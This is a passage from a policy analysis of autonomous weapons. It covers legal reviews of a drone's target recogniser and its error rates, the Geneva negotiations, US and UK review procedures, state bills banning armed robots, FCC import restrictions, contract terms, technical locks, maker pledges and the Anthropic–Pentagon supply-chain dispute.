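|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's test | 400 | 400 | 360 | 8 | 2% |
| First area | 40 | 400 | 36 | 8 | 18% |
| Second area | 4 | 400 | 3.6 on average | 8 | 69% |

The recogniser is the same in all three rows. In the second area the drones hit as many civilian vehicles as in the first but destroy only a tenth as many military ones, so an approval for the first area doesn't apply to the second. The maker can truthfully advertise 94 per cent accuracy, because the recogniser was right about 752 of the 800 test vehicles.

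With R civilian vehicles for every military one, the civilian share of attacks is 0.02R/(0.9 + 0.02R), which reaches half when R is 45. R can change during an operation. If drones destroy 36 of the 40 military vehicles in the first area, four remain among about 392 civilian ones, which is nearly the situation in the second area. In a second wave, the civilian share of attacks would probably be higher than the table shows, since the four remaining military vehicles may be the hardest to recognise.

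No treaty sets a limit that the reviewer can compare with the 18 per cent figure. But if an operator could check each picture before the attack and catch most of the eight mistakes, the duty to take feasible precautions makes it hard to justify skipping that check.

The reviewer should also ask how the recogniser performs at other settings. At a stricter threshold, it might attack only 60 per cent of military vehicles and 0.1 per cent of civilian ones. In the second area, that would mean attacking 2.4 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones, so 14 per cent of the vehicles attacked would be civilian. The drawback is that more enemy vehicles would escape.

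### Evidence on the training data

The 2 per cent is an average, and the error rate may be higher for some types of civilian vehicle than for others. If 40 of the 400 are tractors, the drone might attack six tractors and two of the other 360 vehicles. That would be an error rate of 15 per cent for tractors, and the army would be wrong to use the drone in farmland at harvest time. The maker should therefore give the reviewer separate error rates for tractors, buses, lorries, ambulances and any other type common in the intended area.

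The reviewer should also find out where the labels came from. If they came from footage of earlier strikes, which armies have in large amounts, the label "military vehicle" may only mean that a unit attacked the vehicle. In that case the recogniser will learn that unit's mistakes too. The test pictures must come from different places and days than the training pictures, because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, and splitting them between training and testing would make the recogniser look better than it is.

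A state that imports the drone may not get the training data. It can still test the drone using its own pictures and vehicles, but it should approve a narrower range of uses because it knows less about where the recogniser might fail.

### Tests in the intended surroundings

Governments in Geneva disagreed about how realistic such tests have to be. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said the drafts had come to rely on simulations so that armies would not test weapons in battle. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough.

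Britain is right that a simulation isn't always the best evidence. For a recogniser, footage of real vehicles from the drone's own camera is usually better. Simulation is more useful for scenes that testers can't safely stage, such as a convoy of refugees passing a burning tank. Testers can find ready-made scenes in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a collection of realistic situations in which armies could use autonomous weapons, written for the UN's disarmament research institute. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the institute based four workshops for Geneva delegates on these scenarios, with questions about legal compliance.

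To bring the second area's civilian share down to 18 per cent without missing more military vehicles, the recogniser would have to attack only 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles. To confirm that rate by the 3/n rule, testers would have to try it on about 1,500 different civilian vehicles without a single attack. They would need separate results for dusk, snow and smoke if the army plans to fly in those conditions.

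Some tests should use vehicles that look military but that soldiers are not allowed to attack, such as an armoured ambulance shaped like a troop carrier, or a damaged tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender beside it. If the weapon attacks these vehicles, the engineers would still count each one as a military vehicle correctly recognised, so their error rate won't include these failures.

### Limits on use and operator training

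The review should end in permission with conditions, which might read:

> Commanders may use this version of the recogniser only in daylight, against the listed vehicle types, in an area of at most four square kilometres. Within 30 minutes before launch, a person must count the vehicles in the area without using the recogniser. The commander may launch only if civilian vehicles do not outnumber military ones. Each drone may attack once, and must land or disarm itself 20 minutes after launch.

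At that ratio, about 2 per cent of attacks would hit civilian vehicles. The figures are illustrative. A ratio this low rules out using the weapon in most inhabited places.

The separate count is important because the recogniser would report about 12 military vehicles in the second area when there are four. An operator who relied on that figure would calculate 34 civilian vehicles for each military one, when the true figure is 100. Automation bias makes that mistake more likely.

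Operators therefore need to learn that they can't tell from the drone's error rate how many of its attacks will go wrong. Instructors can check that they understand this by showing them surveys of different areas and asking whether they would launch. Some of the surveys should show areas that are only slightly outside the limits. The Geneva drafts called for training everyone in the chain of command, and the chair added people "in control", because whoever controls a weapon may not belong to the chain of command. In this case, the person who counts the vehicles also needs the training.

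### What reopens the review

Suppose the maker retrains the recogniser so that it attacks 95 per cent of military vehicles instead of 90, but also 4 per cent of civilian ones instead of 2. In the first area it now attacks 38 military vehicles and 16 civilian ones, so civilian vehicles rise from 18 to 30 per cent of those attacked. The maker may honestly call this an improvement, because the drone finds more targets.

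The Geneva drafts had a clause for such changes. It asked states to review later development or modifications that affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or that affect its expected effects. Pakistan told the group that this matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon. Most of the argument was about how large a change has to be:

| Who | Position on the clause |
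|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | Review changes with a "significant" impact |
| Stop Killer Robots | Delete "significant", because it invites permissive readings |
| Britain | Review changes with a "material impact", a standard that legal reviewers already know |
| Ukraine | Keep a separate clause for modified weapons, in whatever words |
| Russia | Delete the clause, because a legal review already covers modifications |
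| United States | Could not accept the clause as drafted on 3 September |

Brazil recalled that the United States had earlier suggested referring instead to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. This has some merit, since the retrained drone can lawfully be used in fewer places than the old one. But the army would learn that only by testing the new version, so it has to test the drone before anyone decides whether the change is substantial. Russia's argument would be stronger if every state already treated a software update as a new weapon.

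A few hours before the adoption, Turkey put its understanding of the paragraph on legal reviews on record. As the United Nations transcript shows, it understood that each state conducts them according to its own obligations. Turkey didn't mention modifications, so its statement doesn't settle whether that clause survived the last night of talks. Anyone who wants to rely on the clause should check the final report. A national rule can be more precise in any case:

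> The army must reopen the review before it uses a recogniser with new parameters or a new threshold, and before it uses the drone in terrain, weather or a conflict that the tests did not cover. It must also reopen the review when the enemy starts using civilian vehicle types, and after any attack on a protected person or object. After such an attack, units may not use the drone until the reviewer decides. In the other cases, they may use only the previously approved version, within its limits, until the reviewer decides.

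The rule covers changes in the world as well as in the software. If the enemy switches from armoured carriers to pickup trucks, a recogniser becomes less accurate even though its software hasn't changed.

### Four concepts and their removal

Drafts of the Geneva text also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A speaker from Nottingham University defined these terms for the group on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. The last column applies the definitions to the drone.

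| Concept | Definition, in substance | Evidence the reviewer could request |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People can anticipate the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | Testers forecast the error rate in a new valley, then measure it |
| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the expected effects | Attack rates for each vehicle type, with margins of error |
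| Traceability | People can record, keep and reconstruct inputs, outputs and behaviour | A log that links each attack to its images, software version and launch order |
| Explainability | People can understand the inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | Evidence of which features make the recogniser classify a tractor as military |

A weapon can be predictable without being reliable, and vice versa. A drone that attacks every snow-covered tractor is predictable once testers have noticed the pattern, but it isn't reliable. A drone that makes a mistake only once in 1,000 encounters may be reliable, even though nobody can tell in which encounter the mistake will happen.

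Pakistan made the fullest argument for keeping all four properties. It argued that human control before an attack and accountability afterwards depend on them. The draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that an attack would be lawful. To do that, they need a weapon that is predictable, so that they can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable, so that it consistently behaves as they anticipated. After an attack, investigators can't hold anyone accountable unless they can reconstruct what happened and understand why.

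Russia objected that the concepts were unclear and that nobody knew how states would apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions but wouldn't accept the terms without them. Israel also thought the terms set no precise standard and singled out "traceable". Britain explained that engineers use this word to mean that a system's data and decision logic can be reconstructed, not that an attack can be traced back to a responsible officer. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably". Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability and was open to a qualifier.

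Russia had a point, since an inspector can't tell from the word "reliable" alone whether 2 per cent is acceptable. But that is a reason to define the terms, and Nottingham's speaker had supplied four definitions with a day left. Switzerland also raised a hard question about how an army could comply with humanitarian law, for instance by estimating harm to civilians, if it can't predict what its weapon will do.

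The draft of 3 September had already dropped explainability, and the other three terms disappeared before adoption. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and had "predictable" and "reliable" removed, along with a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

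The chair's summary to a later United Nations meeting retains only a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". The reference to different circumstances is valuable because a single accuracy figure doesn't satisfy it. However, the chair had said of an earlier draft that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should ensure only that it is possible. Under a literal reading, an army could comply if the maker's engineers can understand the drone, even if the officer who launches it doesn't.

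### The American directive and the British review

The best-known national procedure is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

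The standard concerns broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the system, the mission and even the function within one weapon. In March 2026 American delegates in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Flexibility makes sense for a directive that covers both missile defence and hunting drones, but it gives the reviewer of our drone no numerical limits. The review therefore has to set the limits on area, time and civilian traffic.

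Under the 2023 directive, the drone would need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it before development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in a second review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A separate legal review is compulsory.

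The directive's rules on testing suit learning weapons fairly well. Developers must test the system in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. After a change, explicitly including a change in behaviour caused by machine learning, they must test again to make sure that safety features still work. A retrained recogniser would therefore need to be tested again, though it would not necessarily go back to the senior officials.

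The directive's text did not change in 2025, but the Pentagon may have become less able to enforce it, because in May Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the update is meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities.

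The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, IANS reports. The 2023 text was still the published version then, though it may have been replaced since. The June memorandum also requires AI used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Three months later, American diplomats got "reliable" removed from the Geneva text, so they presumably objected to an international standard rather than to reliability itself.

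Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. A bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put design and safety requirements into law. That would make them more permanent, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress.

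Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review whether new weapons are lawful. Its Ministry of Defence published a guide to these reviews, *UK Weapon Reviews*, in 2016. Military lawyers advise the ministry as it studies, develops and buys a weapon. They ask whether a treaty forbids the weapon and whether it causes unnecessary suffering, is indiscriminate or would severely damage the environment. They also consider how the law is likely to develop.

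The American procedure is more specific about software, and its senior review makes named officials responsible for each decision. The British procedure involves lawyers early, when engineers can still change the design cheaply, but its guide predates the current generation of AI and has no equivalent of the American retesting rule. A state writing its own procedure could sensibly combine Britain's early legal advice with the American retesting rule.

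### What is documented in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use drones with autonomous functions. The best documented of these functions is terminal guidance, in which software completes an attack on a target that an operator picked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such autonomy had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

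That is a large military benefit, and it explains why armies won't wait for a treaty. But a reviewer can't use the figures to estimate harm to civilians, because they measure how often a drone reaches the object somebody chose, not how often the choice was right.

There is much less evidence of drones that choose targets themselves. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without an operator, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Neither source is independent, since Saker sells the Scout and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Anews cautions that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

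A video of a strike also can't show whether the drone selected its own target, because the drone would look the same if an operator had selected the target a minute earlier. Only the drone's log could show the difference, so a reviewer has a practical reason to insist on traceability.

### The school in Minab

Even without autonomous weapons, an army can also attack the wrong place if the software that helps people choose targets uses old data. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article of November 2026, describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

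The American military was using Maven, Palantir's system for combining intelligence and helping people select targets. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). IANS, again citing the Washington Post, reports that an Anthropic chatbot helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, the chatbot had in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported.

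Without the findings, nobody outside the investigation can say how much the software contributed. Palantir's reply and the officials' account could both be true. If a database still listed the building as a military site, software that displayed the entry worked as designed, and a test of the software alone would have found no fault. Additional Protocol I, which the United States hasn't joined, requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a school is not in military use, but an outdated entry that looks certain gives them no reason to doubt.

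A review of such a system should therefore cover its data and the time people have to check that data. If two analysts need 15 minutes each to compare a target with recent images, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts on duty around the clock for a day. Armies prepare many targets before a war, so they can do some of this work in advance, but the last check has to be recent.

> For each target, the system must show the date of the newest image and the date a person last confirmed what the target is used for. If either date is more than seven days before the planned time of attack, the system must withhold the target until two analysts have separately checked it against new images. The system must also show every warning anyone has attached to the target, and the officer who approves the attack must answer each warning in writing.

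Seven days is an arbitrary limit. It would be too long for a building whose use changes from day to day, and needlessly short for a runway. The review should set a limit for each type of target, based on how quickly its use can change.

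## Preventing misuse through sales law, contracts and makers' pledges

Weapons reviews restrain only the armies that carry them out, so they don't cover a robot that a private owner arms. Lawmakers and makers can use criminal bans, import and export controls, contract terms, technical locks and voluntary pledges to prevent that kind of misuse. These measures bind different people, so one that stops a shop may have no effect on an owner who attaches a weapon at home.

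### Banning the sale and ownership of armed robots

Ordinary criminal law covers shooting a neighbour with a rifle mounted on a robot, but it may not cover building or selling the robot. According to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, videos of robots and drones with flamethrowers and other weapons helped prompt a New York bill against building or selling such machines. The table compares that bill, the Responsible Robotics Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025), with the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*.

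| | Massachusetts H.5444 | New York Responsible Robotics Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned acts involving an armed robot or drone | Make, modify, sell, transfer, possess, operate | Make, modify, sell, transfer, equip, use, operate |
| First offence | 18 months to 5 years in custody, at least 18 months of it served | Civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 |
| Repeat offences | Up to 15 years in prison | The same civil penalty |
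| Threatening, harassing or restraining somebody with any robot | Up to 2½ years in custody, a fine of up to $1,000, or both | The same civil penalty |
| Private lawsuits | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Set damages of $500 to $2,000, punitive damages, court orders and legal fees |
| Defence exemption | Defense Department, state National Guard, contractors | Contractors working for the Defense Department |
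| Police exemption | Bomb disposal, destroying property when a life is in imminent danger, related training | Much the same |
| Other exemptions | Research against weaponisation, education and entertainment, each with the attorney general's waiver | Research against weaponisation, with no waiver |

A Massachusetts bill would ban possession of armed robots, with the same prison terms that the state already sets for carrying a gun without a licence. Police could therefore act before anyone used the robot. In New York, police who found an armed robot in a garage would still have to prove that its owner had built, armed or used it. But the Massachusetts bill has no hand-in period, so somebody who already owns an armed robot could face at least 18 months in custody for keeping it. That seems needlessly harsh, and a grace period of a few months would fix it.

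New York's civil penalty is easier to impose than a criminal one because civil cases require less proof, but a seller might treat it as a business cost. At a profit of $4,000 per robot, 25 sales would cover the maximum penalty, unless each sale counts as a separate violation, which the bill leaves unclear.

Both bills define a weapon as a device "designed to" threaten or injure a person. That wording could exclude the kind of machine that prompted the New York bill. The American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower in 2024 and advertised it for uses such as clearing snow and controlling wildfires. New York's bill names flamethrowers as an example of a weapon, but H.5444 doesn't. A robot with a chainsaw seems to fall outside both definitions. A competitor in robot combat, a sport in which people try to disable each other's robots, asked on the New York Senate's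 website for an explicit exemption because the sport's weapons could also injure people.

Sellers could also avoid the bans by selling the robot and the gun mount in separate boxes, since both bills cover only robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon". And neither bill mentions training. Somebody could sell a policy that lets an ordinary robot aim and fire a rifle, and thousands of owners could install it. A legislature could add a clause such as:

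> Nobody may sell a mount, kit or trained policy whose main purpose is to let a robot aim or fire a weapon at people. The exemptions for armed robots also apply to these products.

The clause covers only sales because American courts have treated some computer code as speech, and a ban on publishing a policy for free would be harder to defend.

Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, helped to develop the New York bill, according to the New York State Assembly's *NYS Assemblyman Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney Introduce NYS Responsible Robotics*. The company has a commercial interest, since viral videos of armed robots damage the reputation of all other robots. But a ban also binds competitors that never made a pledge.

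Neither bill has moved recently. The Massachusetts bill reached a Senate committee on 21 May, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) listed no later step as of the end of August. The last action BillTrack50 recorded for the New York bill was a referral to the Senate's consumer protection committee in January 2026.

### The American restriction on foreign robots

Import controls bind makers and importers, and customs officers can enforce them at the border. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them, and new models of listed devices can't get it.

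The FCC had no choice, because the law requires it to list whatever national security agencies specify. According to the FCC's public notice (2026), the agencies fear dependence on foreign suppliers and worry that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans.

The second fear has some basis. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes incidents that the agencies cited. In early 2026 a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, including their cameras and room maps. In September 2025 researchers published a way to take over robots, reportedly made by the Chinese company Unitree, and make each one search for nearby robots to infect.

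Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that the definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including their dock, and have a sensor, a network connection and control software. That includes many robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes fixed arms and drones, though foreign drones have been on the list separately since December 2025. A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and, generally, more than 65 per cent of its component costs are domestic. An American company's robot can therefore count as foreign.

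In its fact sheet, the FCC (2026) also sets out what the restriction leaves alone:

| Situation | Does the restriction prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An importer brings in a new foreign model | Yes, unless the Defense Department approves it |
| A shop sells a foreign model that the FCC authorised earlier | No |
| A federal agency buys a foreign robot | No |
| An owner mounts a rifle on a robot, foreign or American | No |
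| A company sells an American-made robot with a weapon | No |
| A hacker takes over foreign robots already in homes | No |

The restriction may reduce hijacking in the long run, but it does almost nothing to stop owners from misusing their own robots. The approval process also focuses on origin. Applicants must describe their ownership and supply chains and present a plan for moving production to the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). The products approved by late October included a floor cleaner and a South Korean company's entire class of guided vehicles. Where a robot was made is a poor guide to whether somebody can hijack or arm it, so it would be better to require a security test for every connected robot.

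Under a waiver described in the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), makers of robots authorised earlier may still send them software updates that "mitigate harm" until at least 1 January 2029. This clearly covers a patch for a security flaw but may not cover a retrained policy that adds a new skill. The waiver contains no mention of retraining.

Import controls can have large effects. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 per cent year on year after the FCC listed foreign drones. But import controls may also block useful work. K&L Gates notes a proposal to cut the number of foreign robots a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40, which could hinder researchers who look for security flaws.

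### Export controls

Export controls bind sellers in the country that makes the robot. Governments generally require a licence to export an armed robot, but an ordinary patrol robot may not need one. Some rules also depend on the buyer's purpose. Since September 2023, for example, China has forbidden exporters to sell civilian drones abroad for military use.

Such rules fail when somebody resells the product, because an exporter can check its own customer but has little hope of checking later buyers. In April 2022 the Chinese drone maker DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine to keep its drones out of combat. Both armies continued to use large numbers of them, bought through other countries or donated by volunteers.

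### Contract terms

A maker can also forbid misuse in its sales contract. Boston Dynamics told Popular Science that all its customers must accept terms that "prohibit any attempted weaponization of the robot". A maker can enforce such terms by ending support or suing the customer, even where no law forbids arming a robot.

A maker has to find out about a breach before it can act, and it often does so from a video. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot and let people on the internet take turns driving the robot and firing the gun. Boston Dynamics objected publicly, but the show went ahead.

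Contracts also usually bind only the people who agreed to them. Suppose owners resell a fifth of their robots each year. After five years only about a third of the robots (0.8⁵) still belong to their first buyers, and the rest may belong to people who never saw the terms. Even against a first buyer, the maker may struggle to prove in court how much money a video of an armed robot cost it. A contract could address both problems:

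> The buyer may not arm the robot or train it to injure people, and may resell it only to someone who accepts these terms in writing. The buyer must tell the maker who the new owner is. If an owner breaks these terms, the maker may end all support except safety updates and may buy the robot back at half its current value.

The exception for safety updates protects bystanders, who shouldn't face a faulty robot because its owner broke a contract. The weak point is still that an owner can sell the robot for cash and tell nobody.

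### Technical locks

A technical lock restricts anyone who has the robot, whether or not they signed a contract. The maker could design the robot to run only software with the maker's digital signature, to stop when it detects a weapon, or to shut down on a remote command.

Detecting a weapon mounted on a robot is hard, because a rifle can weigh the same as a camera and have its own battery and trigger. Recoil isn't a reliable sign either. A 4-gram bullet fired at 900 metres per second has a momentum of 3.6 kilogram-metres per second. If the robot and rifle weigh 18 kilograms together, the shot pushes them back at about 0.2 metres per second, or somewhat more with the escaping gas. Engineers often train walking policies to withstand harder shoves than that, so the training that keeps a robot upright when someone bumps into it also helps it fire a rifle. A lock triggered by recoil would also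 act only after the first shot.

A signature check is more promising because it could keep an owner from installing a policy trained to hurt people. But it would also keep the rail company from retraining its patrol robot to give workers more room, unless the maker agreed to sign the new version. And it wouldn't stop an owner from steering an armed robot by remote control with the original software.

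Remote shutdown works on an armed robot only while it is connected, and a hacker could use the same channel to stop or steer a whole fleet. The Unitree exploit shows that this is a practical concern.

Makers can also remove a software lock when it becomes inconvenient. For years DJI's software kept its drones from taking off near airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 the company replaced most of these locks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, arguing that operators are responsible for where they fly.

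There is little public evidence on how well any lock resists a determined owner. Both state bills would allow research on this. New York's would let developers arm a robot if their sole purpose is to develop or test protection against weaponisation, while Massachusetts's would require them to get a waiver from the attorney general first. The waiver is better, because without it anyone caught with an armed robot could claim to be doing research.

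### The 2022 pledge and what became of it

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter. They promised not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so, to review customers' plans where possible, and to explore technical protections. They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

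The letter applies only to the companies that signed it, and it provides for no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. An American regulator could perhaps treat a broken promise as deceptive advertising, but for the most part a company that breaks its promise risks only its reputation.

Boston Dynamics seems to have kept its promise. Besides its sales terms and its work on the New York bill, in July 2025 it sent a lawyer to testify for a Massachusetts ban (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*).

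Unitree's record on its pledge is harder to judge. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that looked like a Unitree Go1, and in 2024 the Chinese army showed rifle-carrying robot dogs that observers also identified as Unitree's. Neither case proves that Unitree broke its pledge, because neither shows that it armed the robots or helped anyone else do so. But both show that the pledge achieves little when a company sells cheap robots to almost anybody.

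Other companies have dropped their own limits. Google, whose models now control robots, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons but removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. Axon, by contrast, paused work on its Taser drone.

The most recent case is Skydio, a leading supplier of drones to American police, which did not sign the 2022 letter. On a 2026 podcast, chief executive Adam Bry said that earlier company statements had led people to believe Skydio would prevent the military from arming its drones. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them. Guariglia takes this to mean that Skydio won't restrict what its customers do. That goes a little beyond what Bry said, since he was asked about the military, not the police.

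Bry and Guariglia disagree about armed drones, but both give reasons not to leave the decision to makers. Bry doubts that a company knows enough to make it, while Guariglia points out that a company can change its mind at any time. A pledge is still useful where no law exists, and it places no burden on the public, but a city that doesn't want armed police drones shouldn't rely on one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

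Suppliers have the most trouble maintaining limits on use when the buyer is a government that can punish them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute of this kind with the Pentagon in 2026. Claude isn't a robot, but a company that supplies the policy that controls a military drone could face the same demands.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In response, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products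 and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The designations rested on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the first designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. It called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

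On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

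That reasoning matters for robot makers too. Anyone who sells a learning robot has either trained the policy that controls it or bought that policy from someone who did, and most sellers can send updates. An update can fix a dangerous fault or disable a robot that somebody has armed. If being able to send updates makes a supplier a security risk, makers of military robots have a reason to give up that ability.

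In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that the executive had won in three major cases since 2018.

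The government's case is partly about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and an army can't stop during a war to ask whether a company approves of an operation. MeriTalk reports that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more practical argument on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what many defence contractors do. The limits he describes are much wider than the two Anthropic has defended in public.

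Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that if the model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A supplier may also know better than the buyer where its product fails. If a maker knows that its recogniser mistakes tractors for tanks, refusing to let it choose targets is responsible engineering, and forcing the maker to agree wouldn't make the recogniser more accurate.

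The government's arguments justify buying from somebody else, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' weapons. They don't justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. If refusing a use can cost a company customers outside defence, other suppliers will be slower to tell an army that their product isn't safe enough. But an army also needs to know that a supplier won't add new conditions halfway through an operation. A contract could protect both:

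> The supplier must list all prohibited uses before signing and must not add to the list during the contract. It must not disable a system it has delivered, and it must report any dangerous fault at once. It may refuse to supply new versions for a use it considers unsafe if it gives reasons and 180 days' notice. The government may end the contract at any time, but must not penalise the supplier in other dealings for refusing a use.

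The six-month notice period gives the army time to find another supplier, but it would require a supplier that discovers a serious problem to keep delivering new versions during that time. If a weapon selects its own targets, the army should stop using the affected function as soon as it receives the fault report.
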